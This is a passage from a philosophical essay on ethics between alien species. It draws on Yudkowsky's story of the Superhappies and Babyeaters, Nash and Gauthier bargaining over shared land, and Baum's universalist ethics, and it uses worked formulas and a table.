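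Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the change goes ahead, and many people kill themselves and their children first. In the other, an officer stuns Akon, and the crew destroy a different star. This cuts the route to Earth but leaves the Superhappies free to rescue the Babyeaters' children. Fifteen billion people live in that star's system, and there isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of their children.

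A species-relative theory has particular difficulty with the Superhappies' plan. A life without pain might really be good for the altered humans, who would probably be glad of the change. Akon expects them to regret not having eaten the bodies of infants who died before the change. In the formula M = f(N, C), changing N can change M, so humans could be right both to dread the change beforehand and to welcome it afterwards. The formula doesn't specify which of these attitudes should be the basis for deciding whether to make the change.

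A species' approval afterwards can't be enough to justify changing it. If it were, a slave-owner could justify slavery by giving people a drug that made them love it. A better reason for changing a species is that its present nature leads it to hurt others badly. This reason is stronger for altering the Babyeaters than for altering humans, because being eaten alive is much worse than ordinary childhood pain. But this assumes that we can compare harms to different species.

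Yudkowsky treats the standard of rightness as fixed, and one of his characters tells Akon that the two alien species are not even asking what is right. If so, the humans can be sure that the aliens have not refuted human morality, but the Superhappies still have no reason to leave the humans alone.

### Dividing land by bargaining

When two species can't agree about what is right, they might still make a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for what rational bargainers would agree on. Suppose humans and the hive have 100 units of land to divide, and each unit is worth as much to its owner as any other. If humans get *h* units, the hive gets 100 − *h*. Each side also has a *fallback*, the amount of land it would end up with if the talks failed. Call the human fallback *a* and the hive's *b*. Nash's solution is the division that gives the largest value of

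(h − a) × (100 − h − b).

The first bracket is what humans gain by making a deal, and the second is what the hive gains. The two gains add up to 100 − a − b, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. So each side gets its fallback plus half of the remainder.

| If the talks fail | Land left to share | Humans get | The hive gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have 20 units, the hive has 0 | 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
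| Humans have 20 units, the hive has 40 | 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to make one side better off without making the other worse off, treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike, doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each side's gains, and gives the same answer if we remove options it didn't select.

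But the result depends on bargaining power. The hive gets 20 more units in the second row only because it could keep 40 if the talks failed. It might have become hungrier, or it might just have acquired better weapons. The human share is 50 + (a − b)/2, so each side gains by improving its own fallback or damaging the other's. If the hive became able to seize one more unit from the humans in a war, it could expect one more unit in the peaceful settlement, so the rule gives both species a reason to arm themselves.

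The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the hive consists of two colonies, each of which has to agree and would have nothing if the talks failed. Humans have a fallback of 20 units, and the remaining 80 are now split equally among three parties instead of two. Humans therefore get about 47 units instead of 60, although nobody's needs or strength have changed.

Nash's rule also ignores how much the land matters to each side. Suppose each unit of land feeds one villager through the winter, while for the colony it only makes the honey a little sweeter. Multiplying the human gains by a thousand to reflect this would make the product for every possible division a thousand times larger, so the same division would still have the largest product. The rule therefore works without comparing human and hive interests, but it can't favour the side that needs the land more.

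### Whether two species' interests have a common scale

Counting all interests equally, as Railton proposes, avoids both these faults. It favours whoever would benefit more, however weak they are. But we then need to measure each side's benefit on a single scale.

Let *w* be the benefit the hive gets from a unit of land, compared with the benefit humans get from one. If each unit is worth as much to its owner as any other, the total benefit is

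h + w(100 − h) = 100w + (1 − w)h.

If *w* is 0.99, the total grows with every unit of land we give to humans, so they should have all of it. If *w* is 1.01, the hive should have all of it, and if *w* is exactly 1, every division is equally good. A tiny error in comparing the two species could therefore leave one of them with no land.

With real land, the first few fields usually matter more than the last. Suppose the benefit grows with the square root of the land, so that four times as much land is only twice as good. Then the best division gives humans 100/(1 + w²) units. Humans get 50 if *w* is 1 and about 45 if it is 1.1, so small errors in *w* do less damage. But they get 80 if *w* is 0.5 and only 20 if it is 2, so we still need a rough estimate of *w*.

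It isn't obvious that any natural fact fixes this number. We could watch what members of each species are willing to exchange. Suppose a villager would accept a broken leg to gain ten units of land, and a worker would do so for two. We can learn from these choices how each of them weighs land against a broken leg, but not whether the worker wants land more than the villager does or minds a broken leg less.

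Feelings might be a better guide. In *The Ethics of Outer Space* (2016), Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, would count another species' pleasure equally, as Singer would, "adjusted for its intensity and duration". Duration may be hard to compare between species that think at different speeds. The Superhappies think between fifteen and thirty times as fast as humans, so a minute of pain might seem to them like a quarter of an hour or more. Intensity is even harder to compare. We assume that two people with the same burn feel much the same because their bodies and brains are so alike, and we would have less evidence about what a creature with a very different brain feels.

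There could still be a fact about how intense a hive worker's feelings are, even if it is hard to discover. We might then use pain as a common unit, and measure how much a worker or a villager wants something by how much pain they would bear to get it. But a selfless worker might endure agony for a small benefit to her colony, and this method would give that benefit enormous weight. Railton's theory also counts what fully informed individuals would want, not only what they feel. A worker may want her colony to flourish long after her death, and we could not measure what that is worth to her once she is dead by studying her feelings.

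Another method scores each individual's worst possible outcome as 0 and the best as 1. This gives everyone equal weight, but it treats a creature that hardly minds what happens as having as much at stake as one that is terrified. Someone might defend that as fair, but the defense would rest on a moral choice about the scale, not on a fact about either species.

Differences in group size also make conflicts hard to settle. Suppose a village of 300 people and a colony of 30,000 workers want the same field, and losing it would harm each villager ten times as much as each worker. The total harm to the villagers would then be only a tenth of the total harm to the workers. The workers think and suffer separately, so a villager who objected that the colony is more like one large animal than like 30,000 people might seem to have a weak case. The objection would be stronger for creatures who shared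 their thoughts.

Despite these difficulties, we can still make some rough comparisons. A villager's death surely matters more than a worker's missed meal. A rough comparison is also enough to condemn eating conscious children when the parents could avoid having them. But when both sides stand to lose something serious, a rough comparison may not be enough, and nobody has identified a natural fact that would give us a precise one.

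### Gauthier's morality by agreement

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tries to base morality on bargaining without rewarding threats. He argues that moral rules are limits on self-interest that rational individuals would accept because everyone does better under them. He doesn't assume that the parties care about each other, so his theory looks well suited to villagers and hive workers.

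Gauthier's rule for dividing the benefits differs from Nash's. He measures what each side gives up as a proportion of the most it could have hoped to gain, and tries to make the largest such proportion as small as possible. In the land example this gives the same divisions as Nash's rule. More importantly, Gauthier restricts the fallback. A party may not count anything it gets by making others worse off than they would have been in its absence. If the hive could hold its 40 units only by driving villagers off them, those units don't count, and humans get at least 60.

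He illustrates the reason with a society of masters and slaves. The masters offer to stop using force if the slaves keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the slaves avoid beatings and the masters save the cost of guards. But once the guards are gone, the former slaves have no reason to keep the bargain, because they accepted it only under threat.

This is an improvement, but it may not settle which species should have the field. If humans and the hive reached an empty valley on the same day, each would have had the whole valley if the other had never existed, so it is unclear which makes the other worse off by planting there.

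A more serious problem is that Gauthier's morality covers only those with whom cooperation is beneficial. He accepts that it excludes animals. Baum warns that we should not count on trading with advanced aliens, "just as chickens cannot count on trading with us". The Superhappies do not need human labour or money, so on Gauthier's theory they might owe humans nothing. The Babyeaters' children are in an even worse position, because they have nothing to offer either humans or adult Babyeaters. Those two groups could make an agreement that benefited both of them and did nothing for the children.

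### A society that includes both species

Copp's theory allows that if the village and the colony became one society, new moral facts might apply to everyone in it. Suppose humans and workers share a town, a market and a water supply, and need a rule about floods. It would be rational for the town to choose a rule that both species could trust, such as sending the water wherever fewer residents live or posting a guard from each species at the gate. A worker on guard would then have a duty to follow the rule even when it harmed her colony.

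Under the formula, the joint morality depends on the natures of both species and on circumstances that neither faced alone. Humans need protection from workers who don't share their fear of death, and workers need protection from humans who might kill the queen without realising how much depends on her. Neither species' old morality would have needed rules about these dangers.

As a starting point, Peters suggests in *Cutting the Ethical Pie for Engaging ETI* that if peaceful aliens are about as intelligent as we are, we should build just institutions with them, based on the Golden Rule and on values such as equality, liberty and dignity. If they are hostile, he expects security to come before dignity, though he thinks we should still affirm the aliens' dignity.

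The Golden Rule is less helpful between species than among humans. A worker would want others to kill her if that were the only way to save the colony, so if she treats a villager as she would want him to treat her, she may kill him to save the town. To avoid this, she has to ask what she would want if she had his nature, and then the town must again compare two kinds of interest.

A joint society also can't settle the earlier conflict over whether the villagers and the workers should join together and on what terms. The stronger side may get terms that suit it. If the colony agreed to share the town only if it kept most of the land, the resulting code might preserve that advantage. Copp can say that such a code is unjustified if some other code would serve the whole society better. But how well a code serves the whole society depends on how much weight each species' needs have.

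Some species may be unable to share a society. If humans lived with Babyeaters, the law would have to permit or forbid eating children. Permitting it would require humans to tolerate something that horrifies them, and forbidding it would make the Babyeaters give up what they think goodness is. In a mixed town whose members already depended on each other, a compromise like the Superhappies' might eventually appeal to both sides. But the Babyeaters have little reason to enter a society that would begin by outlawing their morality.

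### Universal ethics

Baum's solution is to apply his equal weighting to every species, because the species anyone was born into is an arbitrary coincidence. A species-relative realist can reply that arbitrary facts about birth often affect what is good for us. A fish was born with gills by coincidence, but it still needs water. This reply shows that different things can be good for different species, but not that a human's good matters more than an alien's, which is the claim Baum denies.

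His standard can demand a great deal. Baum (2010), in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter*, identifies several facts that affect what happens when civilizations meet:

- whether they use the same resources to produce what they value;
- whether they value the same things;
- whether they are equally efficient at producing them;
- whether either could destroy the other.

If the two civilizations use different resources, they may be able to ignore each other. If they need the same resources and aliens are much better than humans at having good experiences, humanity might have to destroy itself to make room for them. This is the problem raised by the *utility monster* thought experiment, in which a creature gets so much more out of everything than we do that we ought to give it all we have. The land example has the same structure, since a species that benefits slightly more from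 every unit gets all 100 units.

Baum accepts that this may sound absurd but regards it as an extreme case of sacrifice for the greater good. Someone who rejects this sacrifice could adopt a universal ethics that gives every individual some protection, regardless of the total benefit. Each species would then keep enough land to live on, and the comparison of benefits would apply only to the remaining land.

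Two species could also both believe in universal ethics but value different things. Baum describes a case in which humans care about good experiences and think aliens are better at having them, while the aliens care about flourishing ecosystems and think humans are better at looking after them. Each species would then want to destroy itself so that the other could do what it does better, and they might race to do so. If both succeeded, nobody would be left to have the experiences or look after the ecosystems.

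A more modest universal ethics might contain only a few principles, such as a ban on causing terrible suffering for a small benefit. It would not need a precise scale, and it would prohibit eating conscious children when their parents could easily avoid having them. It would not determine how to divide a field that two species need about equally, but they could bargain over that once they had ruled out the worst outcomes. The species-relative realist would have to accept that some moral facts are the same for every species. Humans might still have to use force to save the Babyeaters' children, because even a correct argument may not persuade parents who think that sparing a child is treachery.
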